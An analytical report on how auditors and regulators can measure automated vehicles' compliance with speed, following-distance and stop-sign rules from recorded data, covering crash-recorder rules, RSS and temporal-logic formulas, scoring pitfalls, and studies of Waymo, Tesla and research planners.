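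The rules offer little protection against tampering. Regulation 160 forbids any means of deactivating the EDR, and an ordinary download leaves the original data intact. But the IEEE group warned NHTSA that a stranger could plug into the diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the record. It proposed locking the data with encrypted keys that only the owner and people with a legal exception would hold. NHTSA rejected this along with the rest of the IEEE standard, again as outside the scope of the rule. California's read-only requirement protects the stored file from editing, which helps when the company under investigation also maintains the vehicle.

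Proving a speeding case from a recorded speed would require the items that Regulation 160 leaves out (where, when and which car), but recording them would also create a log of someone's movements. This is a serious privacy objection for a private car. It is weaker for an empty robotaxi, whose movements reveal little about anyone, although passengers' trips and the passers-by in the proposed images would still need protection.

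*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much can depend on data outside the mandated recorder. In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million in damages against the company. Tesla contested the verdict.

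The plaintiffs said that the car sent a detailed crash file to Tesla's servers shortly after the impact, and that Tesla then failed for years to produce it. Their expert eventually recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose. No EDR rule would have prevented the delay, because the file was not EDR data. Part 563 ensures that a tool is available to read data such as speed and pedal use from the EDR, but it gives outsiders no way to find out what other data a manufacturer has received.

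California's recorder rule comes closer to a remedy, but it does not apply to driver assistance, so it would not have covered that car. Its three-year retention period is also short for litigation, since the Miami trial took place six years after the crash. The plaintiffs could still get data from the wrecked car because Tesla did not own it, but after a robotaxi crash, one company may own the server, the car and the computer inside it.

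## Measuring speed, following distance and rule compliance from a log

To reach a finding from a log, an auditor needs information that the vehicle may not have recorded, such as the road's speed limit. Following distance and stop signs are harder to assess than speed because the law often sets no numerical threshold, so the auditor has to choose one.

### Speed

The auditor starts by matching the car's position to a lane on a map. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) did this for human drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short traffic recordings from six American cities. It gave each vehicle the speed limit of the nearest lane centre line and excluded any vehicle more than 10 metres from one. The cut-off had to be that wide because the map lacked centre lines for some lanes. But 10 metres is nearly three American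 lane widths, so a car on a motorway could be given the limit of the slip road beside it. Checking the car's heading removes some of these errors. Matching the whole route at once removes more, because a car can't move to a service road and back within a second.

The auditor then needs the speed limit that applied at that moment. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* points out that revised traffic laws take effect on specific dates, so a map of today's limits may not show the limit that applied to an earlier trip. Limits can also depend on the weather. *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a motorway in Madeira where drivers may go 10 km/h faster in good weather. A car driving 8 km/h over the normal limit there is speeding only if the weather is bad, so the auditor also needs a weather record.

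Some studies estimate the speed limit instead of using the posted one. Hajieghrary and colleagues inferred it from the type of lane, and their planner drove slightly over that inferred limit more often than the human it was compared with. An inferred limit is good enough for comparing two drivers on the same road, but it wouldn't support a speeding citation.

Sensor error matters most for small excesses. If a speed reading is accurate to within 1 km/h, as the UN crash-recorder standard requires, a car recorded at 51 in a 50 km/h zone may have been travelling at the limit, but one recorded at 56 was clearly speeding. Position error matters near a change of limit. A car at 20 m/s covers 5 metres in a quarter of a second, so with a 5-metre position error the auditor cannot tell whether a brief excess came before or after the sign. If the excess lasts another ten seconds, it is clearly a violation.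 Some errors also repeat on every trip. A worn tyre turns faster than a new one at the same road speed, so a speed calculated from wheel rotation will be slightly high, and averaging more readings will not correct it. Comparing it with satellite positioning can reveal the error.

The last choice is how to combine the readings. Bogdoll and colleagues divide the limit by the speed and cap the result at 1, so 38 in a 35 mph zone scores 0.92 and any speed below the limit scores 1. They then average the scores, leaving out vehicles traveling below 80% of the limit, because cars in traffic jams would raise the average even though their drivers can't choose their speed.

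Counting only the time when traffic left the car free to speed can greatly change a finding. If a car spends eight minutes in a queue and two minutes doing 44 in a 35 zone, it was speeding for 20% of the trip but for 100% of the time it could have been. The second figure is more useful for detecting rule-breaking for convenience.

### Gap, time headway and time to collision

*Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines the gap as the distance from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead. Logs often record the centre of each vehicle instead. For two cars that are each 4.5 metres long, the distance between centres overstates the gap by 4.5 metres, or nearly a quarter of a second at 20 m/s.

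Time headway is the gap divided by the following car's speed. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so it gives the time until impact if neither car changes speed. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s with 30 metres between them have a headway of 1.5 seconds, but their time to collision is undefined because the gap isn't closing. If the front car were travelling at 15 m/s instead, the headway would still be 1.5 seconds and the time to collision would be 6 seconds. An auditor who looks only at time to collision will therefore miss a car that tailgates for an hour at the same speed as the car ahead.

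Perception errors can also look like tailgating. Bogdoll and colleagues project each car's path three seconds ahead and check whether it meets another vehicle heading in a similar direction. They found that most of the very lowest scores came from scenes in which the perception software had drawn two vehicles overlapping. An auditor should check the underlying sensor data before treating a near-zero gap as dangerous driving.

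Both measures still need a threshold. Bogdoll and colleagues use the three-second rule taught to American drivers, which requires a gap of 60 metres at 20 m/s. Hajieghrary and colleagues' evaluation software counts a headway below 2.5 seconds or a time to collision below 3.75 seconds as a violation. The planner they tested with it has a target headway of only 1.5 seconds, so it can meet that target and still fail the evaluation.

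### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Unlike a fixed headway, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) accounts for how hard each car can brake. It calculates the minimum gap from braking and response time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance and automated-driving company, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They describe it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, since no car can guarantee that nobody will hit it.

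For one car following another, the required gap is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a throughout its response time, which is the worst case, and then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at up to b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

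Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and reaches 21 m/s. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop, so the required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the required gap to 22.0 metres.

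A recorded gap of 30 metres fails if the assumed braking is 4 m/s² and passes if it is 6 m/s², with the result changing at about 4.9 m/s². The result also depends on the other assumptions, such as response time. With braking at 6 m/s² but a response time of one second, the required gap is 36.3 metres, so the same recording fails.

Researchers disagree on what b_r represents. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, defines it as the hardest comfortable braking. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) defines it as the least braking the car is capable of. Using the 3 m/s² comfort limit from Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner gives a required gap of 58.8 metres, close to the three-second rule. A developer that assumes hard emergency braking can justify a much shorter gap.

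The German traffic code requires drivers to be able to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) turns this rule into a similar formula, which includes a reaction time but assumes no acceleration during it. With the same numbers, the formula requires 35.0 metres at 4 m/s² and 18.3 metres at 6 m/s².

| Test, both cars at 20 m/s | Required gap | Recorded gap of 30 m |
|---|---|---|
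| Three-second rule | 60 m | Fails |
| Headway of 2.5 s (Hajieghrary and colleagues' evaluation) | 50 m | Fails |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | Fails |
| German rule as in *SanDRA*, 4 m/s² | 35.0 m | Fails |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | Passes |
| German rule as in *SanDRA*, 6 m/s² | 18.3 m | Passes |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers and regulators to agree on these values early. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must include, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set the same values for everyone. An auditor can use it to check that a developer has made the necessary assumptions. Somebody still has to decide whether 4 or 6 m/s² is right, preferably before anyone looks at the log.

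If a developer justifies 22-metre gaps by assuming that its cars will brake at 6 m/s² when they have to, the auditor can also use the log to check how hard they braked in those situations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study that formally checks RSS, explains that a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely, but one that is too close must make a "proper response" within the response time, which means braking if it is following another car.

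If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap falls below the minimum without the planner causing it, so the auditor should judge how the planner responds over the next few seconds. Braking to rebuild the gap satisfies RSS. If the planner instead stays at 15 metres for a minute, it is responsible for following too closely.

The formula can give too small a gap when the rear car brakes harder than the front one, because it compares only where the two cars stop. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* points out that their positions could overlap before then. With the same speeds and response time as before, if the front car brakes at 5 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car gains about 2.9 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they would collide if the initial gap were smaller than that. An auditor should calculate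 the smallest gap throughout the manoeuvre as well as the gap at the end.

### A stop sign as a formula

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Its basic operators include "always" and "eventually", and a computer can check a recording against a formula built from them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* notes that a formula can produce a robustness value as well as a yes or no, a signed number for how far the recorded trajectory is from violating the rule. Veer and colleagues use robustness values in their planner, where a positive value means the car kept the rule and a negative value means the car broke it.

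Take the rule that a car must halt at a stop line for at least a second. One way to write it is:

eventually, within the last 5 metres before the line: always, for 1 second: speed ≤ 0.5 m/s

The 0.5 m/s allowance, which is below walking pace, is there because sensors rarely read exactly zero. The table shows an invented trace of a car that slows to about 8 km/h and rolls through. The last column is the margin, 0.5 minus the speed.

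| Time (s) | Distance to line (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 | −1.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −1.9 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 | −2.4 |

"Always" takes the worst margin in each one-second stretch, which here covers three consecutive readings. The stretches starting at 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0 seconds have worst margins of −2.1, −1.9 and −2.4 m/s. "Eventually" takes the best of these, so the robustness is −1.9 m/s. The car would have had to go 1.9 m/s slower throughout its best second to comply. If another car's best second had speed readings of 0.2, 0.0 and 0.1 m/s, its margins would be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 m/s, and its robustness would be +0.3 m/s.

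Robustness also makes it easy to allow for sensor error. The calculation only picks out the smallest and largest margins, so if every speed reading is within 0.28 m/s (1 km/h) of the truth, the result is too. The rolling stop, at −1.6, is therefore still a violation, but a result of −0.1 could be sensor error. Position error needs a separate check, because a 5-metre error could make a car that stopped 2 metres before the line appear to have stopped 7 metres before it, outside the zone.

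Comparing robustness across rules is harder because the units differ. A shortfall of 1.9 m/s at a stop sign can't be compared directly with a shortfall of 3 metres in following distance. Veer and colleagues rescale each rule's robustness to a common range, using a constant they choose by hand. An auditor who ranks violations by rescaled robustness should publish the constants, since they affect the ranking.

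Temporal logic can also express deadlines. *ProbGuard* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring software as it runs, includes a rule that a car must set off within 100 time units of a light turning green if nothing is in the way. The monitor starts a countdown when the light is green and the road is clear, cancels it if the car moves, and reports a violation if the countdown runs out. This catches cars that hesitate too long, but a person had to choose the 100-unit limit.

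### Words that resist a formula

Much of traffic law contains no such number. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates parts of the German traffic code for dual carriageways into temporal logic. Each rule has the form "always, if this situation holds, then do that", with the exceptions added to the "if" part. The ban on passing on the right, for example, applies only if the car isn't in an acceleration or diverging lane, isn't in dense traffic, and is either outside a built-up area or on a motorway.

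The logic was manageable, but its terms were vague. The code mentions dense traffic without giving a density, so Esterle and colleagues counted traffic as dense when a car had at least eight others within 20 metres. A driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher speed", which German courts had interpreted as at least 10 km/h faster for trucks. Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars. The code also doesn't define overtaking. An earlier group of researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing and moving back, but a court had ruled that passing is enough.

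A safe distance is hard to define with a formula because it depends on how hard both vehicles can brake on that road surface, and nobody in the following car knows how hard the car ahead can brake. The findings therefore depend on the assumptions. Esterle and colleagues counted many more violations than an earlier study and attributed this to including a one-second reaction time.

A ban on unreasonably impeding traffic requires judging both whether a car is impeding traffic and whether it has a good reason. The German version forbids driving "without good reason" so slowly as to impede the flow of traffic. Esterle and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that called a car too slow if its speed fell a set amount below the average around it. If that amount were 10 mph, a car driving at a 35 mph limit would be impeding traffic when the surrounding drivers were doing 46 mph. The formula also omits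 "good reason", such as ice or a child near the kerb. Adding a list of reasons would not fully fix this, because a court can consider reasons that nobody listed in advance.

Some rules also contradict each other. German law gives vehicles on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way, but it also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues found nothing in the code that makes either rule an exception to the other. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes looking for such conflicts in the British Highway Code by turning its rules into timed state diagrams and running them in parallel. Auditors should refer any conflict found this way to the legislature, because resolving it themselves would in effect be writing law.

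Language models can speed up the translation of traffic rules into temporal logic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which does this for rules from the German code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. But *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) says that these models often produce logic with faulty syntax or missing content unless a person simplifies the legal text first.

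*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* tested how accurately a small language model could work out what traffic law requires of a car. It split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions, trained the model to match each one to the situations it covers, and had the model derive what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features. Compared with requirements written by hand, the model's answers scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a word-overlap measure where 1 is a perfect match, about twice as high as the best alternative tested. The output is useful as a first draft, but a lawyer would have to check it before anyone used it as evidence.

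The researchers also built a monitor that checks a car's movements against these requirements as it drives. They ran it on 20 automated driving systems in a Chinese competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. It flagged 85% of the systems for illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and experts confirmed its findings. Solid lines suit this kind of check because crossing one is a yes-or-no matter.

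### From violations to a score

A violation rate depends on what the auditor divides the violations by. Esterle and colleagues found that about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. When they divided the same violations by total driving time, the rate was close to zero, because lane changes take up little of a trip.

Hajieghrary and colleagues calculate compliance scores by dividing by all time steps, including those when a rule doesn't apply. If a car is near a stop sign for 10% of a recording, it can't score below 90% on the stop-sign rule, whatever it does there. They acknowledge this and use the scores only to compare two drivers in the same scene. A regulator that wants to know how often a car runs stop signs should divide the number the car ran by the number it reached.

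Their stop-sign rule counts a violation at every time step in which the car is within 5 metres of the sign and moving faster than 0.5 m/s. Applied literally, this penalises a car that stops properly more than one that ignores the sign. A car braking gently, at 2 m/s², to halt at the sign spends about two seconds of the last 5 metres above 0.5 m/s, which counts as 20 violations. A car that drives past the sign at 10 m/s covers the same distance in half a second and gets only five. The temporal-logic version avoids this error because it checks whether the car ever halted. Testing each formula on a few invented traces, both lawful and unlawful, is an easy way to find such errors.

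The same paper identifies a subtler problem in scores that depend on a recorded human drive. Researchers often test a planner by having it replace the human driver in a recorded scene. The paper calls the recording of the human drive the log, which is different from the operator log. A score is log-coupled if using a different human recording would change the score even when the planner drove the same way. A log-independent score depends only on the planner's driving, the road and the other traffic.

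Two of the paper's 25 rules are log-coupled, meaning they compare the planner with the human driver in the log. The planner violates the first if it is more than 2.4 metres from where the human was at the same moment. It violates the second if it is more than 4 metres away or its heading differs from the human's by more than about 23 degrees. Sixteen log-independent rules cover safety and traffic law, and the remaining seven mostly cover smoothness.

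On an empty road with two lanes in the same direction, the planner might drive at the same speed as the human did, but in the other lane. Its driving would be equally safe and lawful, but it would break the first log-coupled rule the whole way because a lane is more than 2.4 metres wide.

In the tests, the planner nearly matched the human replay on the sixteen safety and traffic rules but scored 10.1 percentage points below it on the two log-coupled rules. The replay always scores 100% on those two because it can't deviate from itself. Averaged over all 25 rules, the planner did worse than the human in 44 of the 150 scenes and better in 32. On the sixteen safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

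A log-coupled score misleads a regulator if the human driver broke the law. Suppose the human drove at 38 mph in a 35 mph zone and the planner kept to 35. The human pulls ahead by 1.3 metres every second, so after about two seconds the planner is more than 2.4 metres behind and starts to lose marks for obeying the limit, while a planner that copied the speeding would score 100%.

Log-independent scores still depend on the rules and thresholds behind them. Hajieghrary and colleagues wrote their own rule catalogue, and by its standards even the human replay kept enough sideways clearance only 55% of the time. They recommend recalibrating the thresholds before treating the scores as absolute measures of compliance. Averaging across rules can also hide a violation. In their tests, the planner's 2.6-point gain on following distance more than offset its loss on speed limits. An auditor checking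 whether a vehicle breaks rules for convenience should report each rule separately, because keeping a generous following distance doesn't legally excuse speeding.

### The data each measure needs

The operator log probably contains most of the data these measures require. The table shows which of those data mandated recorders are not required to keep. It omits the UN recorder for automated lane-keeping, which stores no speed trace and so supports none of the measures. California's recorder covers only the period before a collision, and the entries in its column depend on the sensor data being complete enough to reconstruct the scene.

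| Measure | Data needed | Missing from US and UN crash recorders | Missing from California's recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed against the limit | Speed, position, date and time, limit in force, sensor accuracy | Position, date and time, limit | Record of limits in force |
| Time headway | Speed, gap | Gap | Nothing |
| Time to collision | Gap, speeds of both vehicles | Gap, other vehicle's speed | Nothing |
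| RSS minimum distance | As above, plus response time, acceleration and braking assumptions | Gap, other vehicle's speed, assumptions | Assumptions |
| Full stop at a line | Frequent speed readings, distance to the line | Distance to the line | Nothing, if the sensors show the line |
| Impeding traffic | Speeds of surrounding vehicles, reason for driving slowly | Both | Any reason the sensors don't show |
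| Resemblance to a human drive | The car's path, a human recording of the same scene | Position, human recording | Human recording |

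## What recorded driving shows about automated vehicles' habits

Most published studies of how automated vehicles drive use recordings that the operator made and selected. A few researchers have filmed the cars from outside, and many others test research software in simulation. The most detailed measurements of a commercial fleet are of software that is now several years old.

### The human baseline

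A robotaxi's compliance figures are hard to interpret without the same figures for human drivers. Bogdoll and colleagues calculated these for two rules, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which also tracks the human-driven cars around each Waymo. On a scale where 1 is full compliance, human drivers averaged 0.867 on the three-second rule (14.3 million readings) and 0.967 on speed limits (4.4 million). Just over half always stayed at least three seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and nearly four in five averaged at least 0.75, which corresponds to a headway of 2.25 seconds.

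The true difference between the two rules is probably larger, because a car with nothing in front of it scores 1 for following distance. Empty road therefore raises the average following-distance score, whereas the speed score leaves out slow traffic.

Drivers kept to the speed limit more than 60% of the time and rarely scored below 0.75, where the score is the speed limit divided by the vehicle's speed. A score of 0.75 therefore means driving 33% over the limit, or 40 mph in a 30 mph zone, although Bogdoll and colleagues describe it as 25% over. They suggest that people take speed limits more seriously because the penalties are higher.

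Waymo has also used its fleet's sensors to measure human speeding. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) reports that over ten days in San Francisco and Phoenix, other vehicles were speeding up to 47% of the time. Axios' *Waymo's monitoring your driving speed in San Francisco* (2023) gives a figure of 33% for San Francisco streets with limits of 25 and 30 mph. *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (2025), by Waymo employees Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, later analysed more than a million trips along individual road segments in the same two cities, counting only free-flowing traffic. Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) summarises the result as 33% to 49% of human drivers speeding, depending on the type of road.

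These figures roughly agree with those of Bogdoll and colleagues, but all of them come from Waymo's sensors and describe people driving near a Waymo. If the Waymo keeps to the speed limit, a driver stuck behind it must too, so the figures may understate how much people speed elsewhere.

Rates of rule-breaking vary strongly from site to site in *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone footage from signalised intersections in several Chinese cities, so a baseline from one place may not suit another. Its software flags anyone who crosses the stop line on red or yellow, so a regulator would have to separate red crossings from yellow ones to get a rate of red-light running.

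### Speed

Waymo's 2023 post says that the company designs its system to follow the applicable speed limits. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports a slightly looser policy for freeways, where the cars may exceed the limit by a few miles per hour in "extraordinary circumstances". Both describe design rather than observed driving. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025), an opinion piece by a planning academic, says that the cars now stand out in traffic because they keep to the limit. The piece gives no measurements, but anyone could check this observation with a speed gun.

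The evidence on Tesla is also anecdotal. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed* describes videos of its robotaxis driving 5 mph or more over the limit. A video can show that a car sped once, but not how often it speeds. Tesla's supervised system lets the driver set how far the car may exceed the limit to match traffic, so its speed depends on both the driver and the software. An auditor would need a record of that setting before attributing the speed to the planner.

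*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* cites press reports that drivers using Tesla's supervised system in a 2025 trial in China faced penalty points after the system repeatedly broke lane and signal rules. The reports don't include the distance driven, so they can't be used to calculate a violation rate.

### Following distance and gaps

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that earlier research concentrated on adaptive cruise control and automated lane-changing, and that much of it relied on simplified models of the software. In late January 2023, they recorded driverless robotaxis directly, without data from the operator. They followed the vehicles around Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in a helicopter with an 8K camera, then extracted the path of every vehicle from the video.

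In a hand check of 60 of the measured distances, the typical error was about 1.1 metres in the distance a car travelled, which implies an error of about 1.5 metres in the gap between two cars. At 10 m/s, that is 0.15 seconds of headway, so one-second and two-second gaps are easy to tell apart in the video.

When a light turned green, seven robotaxis waiting behind human-driven cars each set off about 2 seconds after the car in front. All 169 comparable intervals for the Waymos in the company's released clips were longer. An older traffic-camera study of human drivers found averages of 1.9 to 2.3 seconds, depending on the car's place in the queue, so by early 2023 the robotaxis were starting about as quickly as people do.

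The robotaxis also differed from the clips in 38 stops behind another car and 13 lane changes. Overall, the clips contained too few short headways and too little hard braking.

The samples are small and come from one metropolitan area in good weather. For the stops, Zhang and colleagues report a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the difference is due to chance, but their test treats 29,450 pairwise comparisons as separate evidence when they all come from only 38 filmed stops. The start-up result is more convincing, despite having only seven cases, because the two sets of intervals did not overlap.

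Autoware, an open-source driving system, behaves very differently. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested it in 120 runs behind another vehicle. Autoware never hit the vehicle in front, but its shortest headway while cruising had a median of 8.5 seconds, far above the 2.2 seconds that the assessors consider the upper limit of normal. At 15 m/s, 8.5 seconds is nearly 130 metres. Autoware would pass any of the distance tests in the previous section, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

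*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) evaluates a learned policy that turns images and text into driving actions. The policy kept a safe following distance in 75% to 87% of cases, depending on the conditions, and extra training on the traffic rules added only 2 to 4 percentage points. The same training raised its compliance with a safe-speed rule on icy roads from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance was the harder rule for this policy to keep, as it is for human drivers.

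Other drivers create some of the short gaps in a robotaxi's log by cutting in. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 of Waymo's released clips for drivers who changed lanes directly in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, with a median gap of 7.58 metres, and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars, with a median gap of 9.57 metres. The difference was similar when they compared vehicles travelling at about the same speed.

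At the median speeds, a cut-in left the Waymo with a headway of only about 0.6 seconds. In 91% of cases, however, the gap was not closing, and the Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit the Waymo's caution or trust it to brake smoothly. Both explanations assume that drivers knew how a Waymo would react, which is doubtful for clips recorded when far fewer people had encountered one. Alhuraish and colleagues also take the smaller number of cut-ins ahead of Waymos as a sign that Waymos kept larger gaps. But each clip has only one Waymo and may have many human-driven cars, so the raw counts can't show that.

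### Old clips and new software

The Waymo dataset has contained the same 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each since 2021. According to Zhang and colleagues, later versions add camera, lidar and map data to those clips but no new driving. A study published in 2026 can therefore describe software from before 2021. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) also uses Waymo data, along with recordings from Lyft's former self-driving programme, which has stopped updating its dataset too.

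The clips total 574 hours, which would be about 14,000 miles at an average of 25 mph. By comparison, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

The clips in Waymo's dataset are not a random sample of its driving. Waymo built the dataset around interactions between road users, to help researchers predict how others will move, so a violation rate calculated from it doesn't give the fleet's rate. Researchers then filter the clips further. For example, Alhuraish and colleagues kept only those in which the Waymo drove at 5 m/s or faster for at least five seconds. That suits a study of cut-ins but would be a poor way to find rolling stops. Even a full 20-second clip is too short to show whether a car tailgates for ten minutes.

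Processing also affects the record. Waymo's software estimates where a vehicle was at a given moment using sensor readings from before and after that moment, then smooths the result. This removes errors but can also make sudden braking look gentler. The dataset is especially poor evidence of how vehicles behave at red lights, because 71.7% of its traffic-signal states are missing or unknown, according to a study that Zhang and colleagues cite.

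Old Waymo software can't explain all of the differences that Zhang and colleagues found, because the timing of human drivers differed too. In the clips, the second human driver in a queue crossed the line an average of 2.89 seconds after the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in the traffic-camera study. The choice of clips, the smoothing or the intersections themselves must account for that gap. Because the helicopter footage and the clips also come from different years and cities, Zhang and colleagues can't determine how much each factor matters. They recommend releasing raw sensor data together with outside measurements of the same place and time.

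A regulator who relied on the released clips could therefore criticise the fleet for slow starts that it no longer made by 2023, or miss a habit that Waymo introduced after 2021.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo says it has changed how its cars drive. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that cars that drive too passively become disruptive.

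Her article describes two Waymos weaving through a tunnel. It also describes a third that left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. A pedestrian said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. The report of a rolling stop is second-hand, from a resident who heard about it from a friend, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. The illegal U-turn in San Bruno is better documented, because two police officers saw it.

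In Bindley's article, Waymo confirms only that it made its cars more assertive, and Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking. Later coverage blurred the difference between changing the cars' driving style and admitting violations. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) says that Waymo confirmed the observations. In KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio host attributes the illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres to the new programming, "according to the company".

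Ludwick did describe one deliberate trade-off, between not crossing a double yellow line and not obstructing traffic. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to get past, and Bindley writes that Waymos now do the same. Whether this is lawful depends on the local traffic code, as with the stopped van at the start, but here a developer has publicly explained the choice.

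In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders said robotaxis were overly cautious. One complained that the car might drive another kilometre to make a legal U-turn, and another wanted it to bend the rules slightly in some situations. An operator that loses customers over such delays has a commercial reason to make its planner less strict.

Nobody can calculate a violation rate from these accounts. Waymo told Bindley that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, but most traffic violations don't cause a crash. The accounts don't contradict Streetsblog SF's impression that the cars obey the law, since a car can stay at exactly 25 mph and still squeeze past a double-parked van. To measure the change, researchers would have to film the same streets before and after a software update and count the violations.

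### Whether planners obey signs in simulation

Researchers generally can't run a commercial planner, so they test open ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compares four research systems in simulation, each of which learns to drive directly from sensor data. LMDrive committed up to 2.89 traffic-light violations per kilometre, while Transfuser never exceeded 0.21. But on one set of routes, Transfuser committed 1.54 stop-sign violations per kilometre and LMDrive committed none. Most of the traffic-light violations happened when the light had been red for some time, rather than just as it changed.

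*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on a much wider range of signs. It placed 34 kinds of sign on real street layouts from Moscow and used a separate program to detect violations of each kind. In the routing tests, two paths lead to the destination, and the shorter one is illegal. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

Eight standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases overall, and in at most 1.1% of the routing tests. But Smirnova and colleagues had given them no explicit information about the signs, so a planner that took a forbidden short cut was not breaking the rule for convenience. When the researchers supplied the rules and forced the same planners to obey them, success rates rose to 64% to 80%.

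They also retrained one planner, PlanT-2, on examples of lawful driving and gave it the signs as input. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. It obeyed the sign but never arrived in 24.7% of runs, and broke the rule in only 3.4%. To check that it was responding to the signs, they reran it in 580 of the scenes with each sign's identity hidden.

| Type of sign | Runs | Obeyed, sign identified | Obeyed, identity hidden |
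|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, such as giving way | 120 | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Speed | 80 | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 160 | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| Routing, such as no entry | 220 | 98.2% | 50.9% |

The routing result is the most relevant to convenience. Once the planner had information about the sign, it almost never took the shorter illegal path, though some of those runs may have ended before it could. For one routing sign, the retrained planner had a 100% compliance rate in the full test but collided in 37.5% of runs.

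The benchmark also shows that a developer who chose a planner by efficiency alone could unintentionally encourage violations, because the choice would tend to favor planners that ignore signs. Across nine planners, those that did better on the sign tests tended to score lower on a standard measure of driving efficiency, with a rank correlation of −0.75. PlanT-2 had the highest efficiency score of any planner before retraining, and less than half that score afterwards.

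Smirnova and colleagues fed the sign information directly to the planner, so their results don't cover cases where a camera misses or misreads a sign. They also mostly tested one rule at a time.

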